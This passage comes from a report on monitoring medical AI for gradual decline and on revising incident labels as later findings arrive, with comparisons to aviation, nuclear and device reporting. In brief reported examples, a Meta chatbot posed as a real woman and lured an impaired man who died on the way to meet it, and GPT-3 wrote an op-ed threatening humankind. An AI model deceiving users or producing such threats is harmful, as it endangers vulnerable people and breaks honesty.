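so about one hospital in seven would see as many by chance. Forty missed bleeds would be much stronger evidence. With 400 bleeds and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the expected number, is

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

Forty is therefore more than four standard deviations above the expected 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

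The difference is just as large if the hospital sets an alarm for each count. An unchanged system would reach the limits below only about 2 per cent of the time.

| In 20,000 scans with 400 bleeds | Injuries | Missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at the old miss rate | 2 | 20 |
| Expected after the rate doubles | 4 | 40 |
| Limit for the alarm | 6 | 30 |
| Chance of an alarm after the rate doubles | 21% | 96% |

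The hospital takes two years to perform 20,000 scans. It would take twenty years to see as many injuries as it now sees missed bleeds in two. Precursors, the events that come before harm, such as missed bleeds, are therefore the better signal, provided that staff record every missed bleed and that a missed bleed remains about as likely to cause injury as before.

A smaller decline takes more data to detect. When the miss rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, one hospital can expect 12 misses in a year instead of 10, which is well within normal variation. The fifty hospitals together can expect 600 instead of 500, which is more than four standard deviations above the old level. But a combined count can hide a local problem, just as a pooled rate can hide a bad version. If the miss rate doubles at only one of the fifty hospitals, the total rises from 500 to 510, which is too small a change to notice.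 That hospital's own count rises from 10 to 20, about three standard deviations above its old level.

The supplier should therefore look at both the total and each hospital. It should also expect false alarms. If each of fifty unchanged hospitals has a 2 per cent chance each year of reaching its limit, on average one will reach it every year.

### A monitoring procedure

Monitoring begins with a baseline measured on a known version of the system in the place where people will use it, because a figure from elsewhere can mislead. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations. A hospital that used the developer's figures as its baseline could mistake such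 poor performance for a recent decline.

A baseline also becomes invalid if the correct answer changes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Unless the people monitoring them recalculated the baseline, the chart would have shown a sudden failure on the day the guidelines changed.

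The next step is to choose an indicator, the quantity to watch. For the bleed-detection software, this could be the share of bleeds it misses. For a model that predicts probabilities, it could be the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, which is 1 when the predictions are right on average. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center calculated this ratio each month for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The researchers noted that they might miss patients who went to a different hospital. If more patients did that, the ratio would fall, and the model would appear to overestimate the risk.

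A radiologist usually settles within hours whether a scan shows a bleed, but a model that predicts emergency visits over the next 30 days cannot be checked for a month. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (2023) describes such a model for cancer patients. Before the outcomes were known, the model's developers monitored it with "leading" indicators, such as the quality of the incoming data and the pattern of its predictions. The hospital could likewise track the share of scans that its software ranks as urgent. If that share fell by half in the week after a new scanner arrived, somebody should investigate at once.

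Changes in a system's inputs can be monitored without outcome data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) proposes that manufacturers periodically compare the data their devices receive with the data used to validate them, as part of the monitoring that EU device law already requires. But this comparison can flag input changes that don't make the answers worse, and it can't detect a change in what counts as a correct answer, because the inputs stay the same.

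Afdideh and colleagues, who published their proposal for adaptive medical AI in March 2026 and a revised version in October, combine both kinds of indicator. Their drift score is the share of input features whose distribution differs significantly from a reference. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift, and one above 0.90 as major drift. An alarm about the model in use sounds on any of three conditions:

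- its performance on new patients falls below a fixed minimum
- its performance on new patients falls below its result on a fixed test set by more than a set tolerance
- the drift score exceeds 0.90

Afdideh and colleagues tested the drift score on real patients from a second hospital. The score reached the limit for minor drift in none of the batches of 100 patients, 11 per cent of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. No batch from the original hospital caused a false alarm, though they caution that the true rate may not be zero. The hospital in the example scans 500 patients in about 18 days, so such a check could be far quicker than waiting two years for 400 bleeds.

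That comparison is somewhat generous, because scans are a different kind of data and a switch to another hospital's patients is more abrupt than a gradual decline. Even with this switch, the score never rose above 0.90, so the third condition alone would not have raised an alarm about the model in use. The first two conditions could have raised one, but checking them requires knowing the patients' true outcomes.

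The limit can be too loose or too tight. In the sepsis simulation by Afdideh and colleagues, one updated model detected 70.2 per cent of cases, above the 65 per cent minimum but below the first version's 72.3 per cent. A second rule, which sends any loss of more than 1.5 percentage points to clinicians for review, caught the decline. But when the researchers repeated the calculation on resampled test patients, they got the same decision only 59 per cent of the time, so the loss was close to what chance could produce.

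The second example is software that outlines brain tumours. The alarm was set to sound whenever performance on new scans fell below that of the previous batch, and it sounded when the average overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.748 to 0.745. An alarm with no tolerance for small drops would sound about half the time even if nothing had changed.

The hospital might set the limit for its own software at 30 missed bleeds in each block of 400. Ten similar hospitals could fill a block in about ten weeks by pooling their data. If they checked a running total every week instead, it would exceed the limit by chance more than 2 per cent of the time, so they would need a higher limit.

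The last step is to decide in advance who will respond and how. At 30 misses, the hospital might have a radiologist look through the ordinary queue every hour while the supplier compares the latest release and the new scanner with the ones they replaced. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, suggests that hospitals cannot assume this has been settled. The limit has little value if the supplier assumes that the hospital is watching and vice versa.

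UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, has a related tool called the safety performance indicator, which pairs a measurement with a limit and ties both to a claim in the safety case. A developer might claim that its vehicles pass too close to a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 encounters, and then count close passes on the road. If the vehicles exceed the limit, the claim is probably false, and the developer must find out why even if no cyclist has been hurt. Because the limit is tied to a claim, the developer can more easily tell which part of the safety argument has failed.

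### Whether crossing a limit is an incident

Under most current definitions, crossing a limit is not an incident in itself. If the hospital recorded 40 missed bleeds, the decline would be an OECD hazard. It might also be an OECD incident, since a "series of events" can qualify if it leads to harm. But if four patients were injured when two injuries were expected, nobody could tell which injuries the decline had caused, or be sure it had caused any.

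Device law is also unclear about gradual decline. If a system is specified to catch 95 per cent of bleeds but misses 10 per cent over two years, the supplier has a reason to call that a malfunction, though a MAUDE report is supposed to describe a particular case. In the March version of their proposal, Afdideh and colleagues link an alarm to the duty to monitor devices under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and say it could lead to a serious incident notification, depending on severity. They call these links analogies and advise manufacturers to consult a lawyer.

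The main reason to call the crossing an incident is to get people to act on it. Incidents have deadlines and investigators, and people at other hospitals read about them, whereas a decline that appears only on the supplier's internal chart may get none of this attention. The patients in the opening example would be hurt as badly as the victims of a sudden failure, and there could be more of them. A rule that counts only separate events gives a supplier little reason to look for a slow decline.

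One argument against counting a crossed limit as an incident is that suppliers choose their own limits. A supplier that set its limit at 25 missed bleeds would record more incidents than one that set it at 40, even with identical software, and a supplier that did no monitoring would record none. If regulators or customers compared the totals, they would reward lax limits. Some crossings will also be false alarms caused by an unlucky run of cases. And a register that already lists the 40 missed bleeds would count the same patients twice if it added the crossing as a forty-first event.

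These objections justify leaving crossings out of the incident count, but they do not justify keeping crossings private. A register could give them their own entry type, such as "performance decline", and require a report of each one. The entry would state the version, the period, the expected and observed counts, the limit and the date it was set, and would link to the individual missed bleeds. If the investigation found that the decline had injured patients, the register could apply its ordinary definition of an incident. Regulators would have to review the limits, since a supplier could otherwise avoid reports by setting generous ones.

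### Prevented harms that look like false alarms

A system's measured accuracy can decline because the system is working. Suppose a model warns doctors which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 100, and 50 of these would develop sepsis without treatment. The doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 50 cases. The share of flagged patients who develop sepsis is then 20% instead of 50%, so the model looks less accurate even though its predictions haven't become worse.

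| Among 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and develop sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and do not develop sepsis | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and develop sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 50% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 83% | 67% |

Sepsis cases have halved, from 60 to 30, but the model looks worse on both of the usual measures because the 30 patients who avoided sepsis thanks to its alerts are recorded as false alarms. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look worse. A monitoring rule based on either measure might flag a decline, and the hospital might switch off a model that was helping to protect its patients.

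Retraining can turn this apparent decline into a real one. The new data include 30 patients who had early signs of sepsis and stayed well, so the next version may learn that those signs are harmless. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). Their simulation used data from 130,000 critical care admissions and two models, one predicting death and the other acute kidney injury. They published the final study in October 2023, and I.M. Matters (2023), published by the American College of Physicians, summarised the results.

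In the first scenario, the researchers simulated using the mortality model and then retrained it once. It lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. In the second, they developed the mortality model after the kidney model had been in use, and the mortality model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. In the third, they introduced both at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. A hospital that acts on one model's warnings can therefore damage another model's data.

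The real losses could be larger or smaller, because a simulation has to assume how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works. Still, the problem applies to newer monitoring proposals. Afdideh and colleagues add each batch of new patients to the training data whatever they decide about the updated model. They ask experts to confirm the outcomes, but confirming that a patient did not develop sepsis does not establish what would have happened without the alert.

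In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions. A hospital could then separate patients treated because of an alert from the rest before it calculates an error rate or retrains a model. It still would not know which of the treated patients would have fallen ill without treatment. It could estimate how many by withholding some alerts at random, but few doctors would accept that for a life-threatening illness.

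The bleed-detection software is less affected by this problem because it detects something already present. Treatment doesn't change the original scan, so a radiologist can check the software's result afterwards. There is no equivalent image for checking a prediction of sepsis. When a patient is treated after an alert and stays well, the accurate entry is "no sepsis after treatment". "False alarm" should be used only when there is evidence that the patient was never in danger.

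## Which later findings justify a new label

A hospital may learn something new about a missed bleed months after labelling the event. What it learns can concern any of five things:

- the outcome, as when a patient who seemed well turns out to have an injury
- the cause, as when an engineer discovers why the software missed the bleed, or that somebody else made the mistake
- how close a near miss came to harm, as when a second reading shows a larger bleed than the first
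- the definition in force, as when a new law counts events that the old one left out
- the system's present behaviour, as when the latest release misses more bleeds than the previous one

This report uses a provisional ordering of later findings, not a published standard. Findings about an event's outcome, its cause or how close a near miss came to causing harm can show that the original label was wrong. A new definition doesn't change the facts, but it may justify adding a second label beside the first. The system's present behaviour changes the estimate of future risk but is not by itself a reason to relabel anything.

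### One missed scan, from March to January

Suppose the law, much like the OECD, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm. On 12 March, release 4.1 of the hospital's software ranks a scan showing a bleed as routine, and a radiologist reads it two hours late. The patient goes home apparently well. The hospital records a near miss with "no harm", and four findings emerge afterwards.

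| Month | Finding | Label of the March event | Risk estimate | Search for similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | The patient has a lasting disability | Becomes an incident, if the delay contributed | Rises, because delays injure more patients than the hospital thought | Other patients recorded as unharmed after a delay |
| August | Release 4.1 ignored images from one type of scanner | Still an incident, now with a known cause | Rises for patients on that scanner and falls for the rest | All scans from that scanner type under release 4.1, at every hospital |
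| October | An update doubles the miss rate | No change | Doubles for the new release | Scans since the update |
| January | The law now counts near misses as incidents | An incident under both definitions | No change | Past near misses, to recount earlier years |

The June finding does not quite justify a new label, because the bleed might have disabled the patient even with a prompt reading. If a neurologist judges that the delay probably contributed, the event becomes an incident dated 12 March, when the software failed. The hospital then counts two injuries among the year's ten missed bleeds instead of one, which raises its estimate of P2, the chance that a missed bleed leads to injury, from 0.1 to 0.2. Ten patients are too few for a firm estimate, but the hospital now has good reason to contact the other eight.

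In the August case, suppose the affected scanner takes 300 of the hospital's 10,000 scans a year. About six of those scans show a bleed, and release 4.1 missed all six. It missed four of the other 194 bleeds, or about 2 per cent. The overall miss rate of 5 per cent therefore understated the risk for patients on the affected scanner and overstated it for everyone else.

The finding also changes which events count as repeats. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. Until August, all ten missed bleeds looked like variants of one problem. Now six have a known cause in common, and the other four are still unexplained.

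A finding about the cause can also remove a label. If the August investigation had shown that the software ranked the bleed as urgent and a clerk moved it down the list, the patient's disability would be the same, but the event would no longer count as an AI incident.

This patient's injury met the old definition of an incident too, so the January change doesn't affect its label. The eight other patients' near misses now qualify as incidents, but the hospital may not have to report them, since a new reporting duty usually covers only events after it takes effect.

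### Whether a later change can alter an earlier outcome

The October update cannot have delayed a reading in March, because it did not exist then. Likewise, if the update had fixed the fault instead of making it worse, the patient would still be disabled and the event would still be an incident.

But the update can lead engineers to a cause that was already there. While looking into the October decline, they might notice that the new release gives low scores to bleeds near the base of the skull and wonder whether release 4.1 did the same. They can check by running the stored scans from March through a saved copy of release 4.1. If the old release also fails on them, the hospital should revise the cause it recorded for March. If only the new release fails, the update introduced the flaw. If nobody kept a copy of release 4.1, the hospital should record the cause only as possible.

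Whether release 4.1 malfunctioned depends on what the supplier had specified in March. If a later version gives the March scan a high score, this proves that software can detect the bleed, but not that release 4.1 malfunctioned. For the same reason, the supplier cannot excuse the March miss by lowering its specification afterwards.

The principle is hardest to apply to events without clear dates. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues add that a long incident may involve several versions of a system,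 each with its own technical causes.

If the hospital kept a single entry called "software misses bleeds" open from March to December, the October update would be part of that incident and could justify raising its severity. The principle therefore keeps the label fixed for a dated event, such as one missed scan, but not for an entry that is still open. The hospital can avoid this problem by closing the entry whenever the software version changes and linking it to a new one.

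### When new knowledge changes a near miss

The label of a near miss depends on what could have happened as well as on what did, so people should be free to change the label as they learn more about what was possible.

Later findings justify a new label if they are about the conditions at the time of the event. Suppose a hospital labeled eight two-hour delays in March as near misses. If a specialist looks again at one patient's scan and finds that a suspicious bright spot was a harmless calcium deposit, no delay could have hurt that patient, so the event was never a near miss. If a clinical trial published in November shows that a two-hour delay is more dangerous than doctors had believed, the other near misses came closer to harm than the hospital thought, even though the trial changed nothing about the patients' condition in March.

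A later change to the system does not justify a new label for an earlier outcome. If the hospital lets the software mark scans as read starting in December, each missed bleed becomes more dangerous, but the March patients did not face that danger. Their risk depended on the software, staff and procedures the hospital had in March.

The label can also depend on why no harm occurred. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. At the hospital, a late reading would be near harm if a radiologist found the scan by chance in the ordinary queue, but probably not if the software's own alarm for unread scans prompted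 the reading. An activity log found months later could show which of these happened and so change the label, even though nobody was injured in either case.

This rule keeps routine successes out of the database, but it works poorly for systems that change. An update may remove an alarm that worked in March, and a hospital that had not recorded how often the alarm was needed would not know how much protection it had lost.

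Some near misses will stay uncertain regardless of later findings. Paeth and colleagues point out that a causal claim means the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently, and that it may be impossible to know whether this is true. For instance, the logs may be gone. It is then better to label the near miss "unresolved" than to guess.

### The pull of a known outcome

People can also revise labels too much. Once the hospital knows that a patient is disabled, the low score in March looks like an obvious warning.

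Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read short descriptions of four unfamiliar events, two historical and two from psychotherapy. One described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students received only the description. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true, though in most cases it was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

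Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. Across the experiment, students rated an outcome as more likely when it had been reported to them in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If a doctor would have put the risk from a two-hour delay at 10 per cent, doubling the odds would raise that to about 18 per cent once the doctor knew of the disability.

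The outcome also affected which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp setbacks. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An investigator who knows how a case ended might likewise give more weight to evidence that fits the ending.

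In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have known without it. Telling a reviewer to disregard the disability is therefore unlikely to be enough.

These results may be less reliable than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, records one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff's participants were also students judging wars and therapy patients, rather than specialists judging scans in their own field. The size of the bias among accident investigators is unknown, but precautions against it take little effort.

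Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from an outcome. He imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, and then hears that they won another. The judge may properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50 per cent. Similarly, the June disability is evidence about how often delays injure patients, but not evidence that somebody should have foreseen this injury.

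Outcome bias is a related error in judging the quality of decisions. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. People rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, even though most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

Suppose two patients at the hospital have identical bleeds and wait the same two hours, but only one is left disabled. Their outcomes justify different harm labels, but they don't justify calling one delay a design failure and the other bad luck, because the software made the same error in both cases. To avoid this, the hospital could have someone assess the cause and danger of each delay without knowing the patient's outcome, with the disabled patient's scan mixed in among the others. Only the reviewer who labels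 the harm needs to know the outcome.

### What the record has to keep

To relabel events without losing track of what people knew, the hospital needs to record the date of each event and the system's version. For each label, it needs to record the classification date, the version of the definition used and the reason. It also has to keep every earlier label. For the March scan, the record would start with the event date and release 4.1, followed by these entries.

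| Classified on | Label | Definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Near miss, no harm found | First version | Patient well at discharge |
| 20 June | Incident, cause possible | First version | Neurologist thinks the delay contributed to the disability |
| 9 August | Incident, cause known | First version | Release 4.1 ignored images from this scanner type |
| 5 January | Incident, cause known | Second version | Definition widened, facts unchanged |

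October has no entry because the update belongs in the risk assessment. The March entry remains as evidence that the hospital had no sign of an injury at the time. Without it, someone reading the record in January might conclude that the staff had ignored an incident for three months. Atherton and McGregor similarly advise editors to guard against hindsight by preserving the chronology and distinguishing what people knew at each stage.

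Existing forms cover part of this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template has fields for the software version and for the dates when an incident started, ended and was discovered. But it does not define the end date, which could mean when the system was repaired or when the harm ended. They suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. A further field for the date of classification would let later readers reconstruct what a register contained at a given time.

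The OECD's incident monitor publishes a short AI-written reason for each label, which helps readers see which facts the label depends on. In OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), a cognitively impaired man of 76 had a fatal accident on his way to meet a chatbot that had posed as a real woman. According to the published reason, his death was a direct consequence of the system's outputs. Somebody might dispute "direct", since an accident intervened, but the label would still apply because the OECD definition also covers indirect harm. Evidence that he had been travelling for some other purpose would invalidate the label.

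### How the AI Incident Database moves entries

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020 with one category, the incident. Two years later, its editors had a backlog of reports about dangers that had not yet led to an event. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They hoped the new category would also encourage companies to disclose problems early and leave classification for later.

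Their main example was a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The editors had held the reports back until there was a known case of the system misidentifying a Palestinian, at which point they could attach the reports to a new incident. McGregor and colleagues recognised that the system's existence could itself count as a privacy violation, in which case the harm had already happened. Listing the reports as issues kept them in the database while that question stayed open.

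The definition of an issue covers both harms that have not yet occurred and harms that have occurred but have not been detected. If a harm occurs after the report, it is a new event with its own date, and the old report becomes background to it. For instance, a fabricated legal citation in a private draft is an issue or a product error under the current guide, and a later court filing that contains it is an incident. If someone discovers a harm that had already occurred, the original event deserves a new label, as with the March patient's disability.

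Entries have also moved down. The AI Incident Database (2022) lists six incidents that its editors turned into issues after revising the definition, with a reason for each:

- A contest in understanding ambiguous sentences had exposed a weakness in the technology but harmed nobody.
- Researchers had found a vulnerability in Tesla's lane recognition, with only projected harms.
- A healthcare company had tested GPT-3 for medical tasks without deploying it.
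- A student's facial recognition app had raised fears of harms that had not yet occurred.
- In an opinion article that GPT-3 wrote for the *Guardian*, the model had threatened to destroy humankind, but it was unclear who had been hurt.
- A neural network had written bad Christmas carols, which were meant to be funny and, in the editors' view, were.

Nobody had discovered anything new about these events. The editors also named two candidates for later removal. One was a different kind of case, a well-known story about software that failed to recognise tanks, which the editors suspected had never happened.

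The old entries remain visible. The AI Incident Database's page for the contest, *Incident 21*, still has its number and title, with "(migrated to Issue)" added. This is better than deletion because people who cited the incident can still find it and see what happened to it. The current guide is less strict about reversals. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, Atherton and McGregor allow editors to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. They tell editors not to change an incident's boundary silently, but they make notes on later developments optional.

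In the Goals, Methods and Failures classification scheme, annotators label technical causes as "known" or "potential". Paeth and colleagues explain that annotators also record their reasoning and the relevant passages from the source reports so that experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label. For the March scan, the August finding would change the cause from "potential" to "known".

In the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm scheme, annotators answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to questions such as whether the technology can be clearly linked to the outcome. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two people classify each incident independently, and separate fields show whether a date or a number of victims is an estimate. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

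A label marked "potential" can still be wrong. The page for the 2016 contest lists the transformer as a "potential" technology behind the entries, but researchers first published that model design in 2017. Whoever added the label was probably thinking of language models from a later year. Showing the date of the event next to the date of the classification would make such errors easier to catch.

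### Comparing years after a definition changes

Suppose a regulator counts 40 incidents in one year and 60 in the next, and the wider definition took effect between them. The total appears to have risen by 50 per cent. If the regulator applies the wider definition to the first year as well and finds 55 incidents, the rise is only 9 per cent:

60 / 55 − 1 ≈ 0.09

Fifteen of the twenty additional incidents came from the change in definition. The regulator could also apply the old definition to the second year. Suppose that gives 43 incidents.

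| Definition used | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever was in force | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Wider definition for both years | 55 | 60 | +9% |
| Older definition for both years | 40 | 43 | +8% |

The figure of 55 is probably too low because hospitals did not have to record near misses in the first year, so the regulator can find only those that somebody happened to write down. The true rise under the wider definition may therefore be smaller than 9 per cent, or the number may have fallen. The comparison under the older definition is more reliable because hospitals were looking for injuries in both years, but it does not cover near misses.

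Late findings also distort the comparison. Suppose that during the second year, six more events from the first year turn out to meet the wider definition, bringing the first year's total to 61. If the initial count for the second year is 60, events seem to have fallen slightly, but the second year's patients have had less time for their injuries to come to light. The regulator should compare the two years after the same amount of time, for example by using the counts known twelve months after each year ended. This is possible only if the register records the date of every classification.

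Editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under what the database calls "adaptive criteria", with a growing set of rules. The October 2026 guide applies by default to new incidents and to old ones under active revision, so the database will contain records made under different rules for some time. Editors should name the AI system involved in a new entry wherever the evidence allows, but they need not research the system when correcting an old entry for another reason. An apparent increase in incidents involving a particular product could therefore come partly from better labelling. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging duplicate names changes the totals without any new event, and they advise researchers to record the date of the copy they used.

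Categories can become useless if nobody revises them. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on pre-transformer technology would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme makes new entries informative again but makes them hard to compare with old ones. A register can reduce this problem by storing the facts of each event separately from its category, so that someone can reclassify old events under the new scheme.

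## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and road transport revise a classification

Industries with long experience of accidents have procedures for correcting an early classification, because the people who file the first report rarely know everything about the event. The EU's newer rules for AI also allow reporting in stages.

| Procedure | What triggers a revision | Who makes it | Deadline | What happens to the first version |
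|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened air accident investigation | New and significant evidence | The country that investigated | None set | Varies by country |
| International rating of a nuclear event | Fuller information | The national authorities | None set | A final rating replaces it, with any difference explained |
| US nuclear event notice | Analysis shows that the event was not reportable | The plant's operator | None set | It stays public, marked as retracted |
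| US medical device report | Information missing from the first report | The manufacturer | 30 days | It stands, and a supplement gives the changes |
| US crash report for automated vehicles | New information in any of nine fields | The company that reported | The 15th of the next month | It stays on file, and a complete new version follows |
| EU AI Act report | The first report was incomplete | The provider | None set | The Act does not specify |
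| EU code for general-purpose models | The incident continues, or ends | The developer | Every four weeks, then 60 days after the end | Later reports update it |

All of these revisions depend on information about the event itself, and none of the procedures requires a review of old events when the product changes.

### Air accidents

*Annex 13* (2024), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigating air accidents. Under its definitions, a flight has an accident if somebody on board dies or is seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers major structural damage or goes missing. A serious incident is an event in which an accident was highly probable. The two differ "only in the result", so later news about a passenger's injuries can change the classification from serious incident to accident.

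In aviation, a hospital stay makes an injury serious if it lasts more than 48 hours and begins within seven days of the injury. If turbulence throws a passenger against the ceiling and she enters hospital five days later for a three-day stay, the flight is classified as an accident. The stay wouldn't count if it began on the ninth day. Most broken bones and any injury to an internal organ count as serious whenever doctors find them.

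ICAO classifies an injury as fatal if the person dies within thirty days of the accident, a limit it sets "for statistical uniformity only". If a passenger dies on day 31, the death is not counted as a fatal injury, but the event is still an accident because the passenger had a serious injury, and investigators can still conclude that the crash caused the death.

A fixed limit makes different years comparable. Deaths are counted for thirty days after every accident, so the count for one year can be final on 30 January of the next. But the limit suits plane crashes better than harms that develop slowly. At the hypothetical hospital, doctors recognised on 20 June, 100 days after the software's error, that the patient with the missed bleed was disabled. A register that excluded injuries found after thirty days would still have listed the event as a near miss. The hospital could use a fixed period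 for its annual totals and still revise the label of each event at any time.

Under ICAO rules, if new and significant evidence about causes appears after an aviation investigation has closed, the country that conducted the investigation must reopen it. If a different country started the investigation, that country must first consent. ICAO sets no deadline for reopening and does not define "significant".

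Reopening an investigation tends to change the stated causes more than the classification. A missing aircraft, for example, counts as an accident once the official search ends without finding the wreckage. If somebody finds it years later, the country that ran the investigation may consider reopening it. Investigators might then learn why the aircraft crashed, but the event was already classified as an accident.

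The country that decides whether evidence is significant may have to admit that its own first report was wrong. This difficulty remains even though Annex 13 requires investigators to be independent of the aviation authorities. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) announced changes to the annex meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "never officially closes an investigation". Under its rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, any interested person may submit new evidence, and the board must add it to the file if it is relevant and probative. An outsider therefore doesn't have to persuade the board to reopen an investigation before it will consider the evidence.

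Countries also differ in how they file a second investigation. Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB, 2025) lists two reopened cases. It gave a new number to the reopened investigation of a jet's ditching near Norfolk Island in 2009, but kept the old number, with an "A" added, for a fatal crash in Spencer Gulf in 2000. A count of the numbers would give four investigations of two accidents. The list also shows how a first version can get lost, because its Norfolk Island entry gives the reopened report's file name in the columns for both the original and the reopened report.

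### Nuclear ratings and retracted notices

International experts developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to communicate how serious an event at a nuclear installation is, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's user's manual (IAEA, 2009). The scale has seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. An event whose rating rises from 3 to 4 is therefore reclassified from an incident to an accident.

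The authorities of the country where a nuclear or radiological event happened decide its INES rating. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* says they may issue a provisional rating if they do not yet know all the circumstances, and revise it later. Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* adds that a definitive rating follows, with an explanation of any difference. Neither source gives a deadline for the definitive rating.

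The best-known revision concerned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, the Japanese regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4. On 18 March it gave reactors 1, 2 and 3 separate ratings of level 5. On 12 April it raised the accident's rating to level 7, previously given only to Chernobyl.

The rating rose in April because the regulator had better estimates of the release and now treated the three reactors as one event, not because conditions at the plant had suddenly worsened. Two Japanese bodies estimated that the plant had released radioactive material equivalent to 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, most of it in March. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. Each step on the scale represents roughly a tenfold increase in gravity, as Foro Nuclear notes, so the official seriousness of the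 accident rose about a hundredfold in 25 days.

A scale can also be applied to events that happened before it existed. The Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, four years before experts developed INES, and later received a level 7 rating. It released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, and the Japanese estimates for Fukushima, on the same measure, were 7 and 12 per cent of that amount. Because level 7 has no upper limit, both accidents have the same rating despite a roughly tenfold difference in their releases.

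Operators of American nuclear plants can also withdraw a label. The NRC does not require them to use INES, though it sends ratings to the IAEA for applicable events. They must, however, notify the NRC of certain events within hours, often before their engineers have finished analysing what happened. If the analysis shows that the event was not reportable, the operator may retract the notice and explain why.

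Suppose a cooling pump performs badly in a test, and the operator reports that a safety system might not have worked. Three weeks later, engineers calculate that the pump would still have delivered enough water, so the operator retracts the notice. Under NUREG-1022, the US nuclear regulator's reporting guidance, a retraction has no fixed deadline but should come soon after the operator completes its review. The original notice remains public, along with the retraction and the reason for it.

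The calculation justifies a new label because it concerns what the pump could have done on the day of the test. But operators have more reason to look for calculations that support a retraction than for evidence that they should have reported some other event. Keeping the retracted notice public at least lets outsiders examine the operator's reasoning.

### Medical devices and misfiled deaths

Under *§ 803.56* of the Code of Federal Regulations, an American manufacturer must send the FDA any required information about a device event that it did not know, or could not obtain, when it filed its first report. It has 30 calendar days after learning the information to do so. The supplement must identify the report it updates and contain only new, changed or corrected information.

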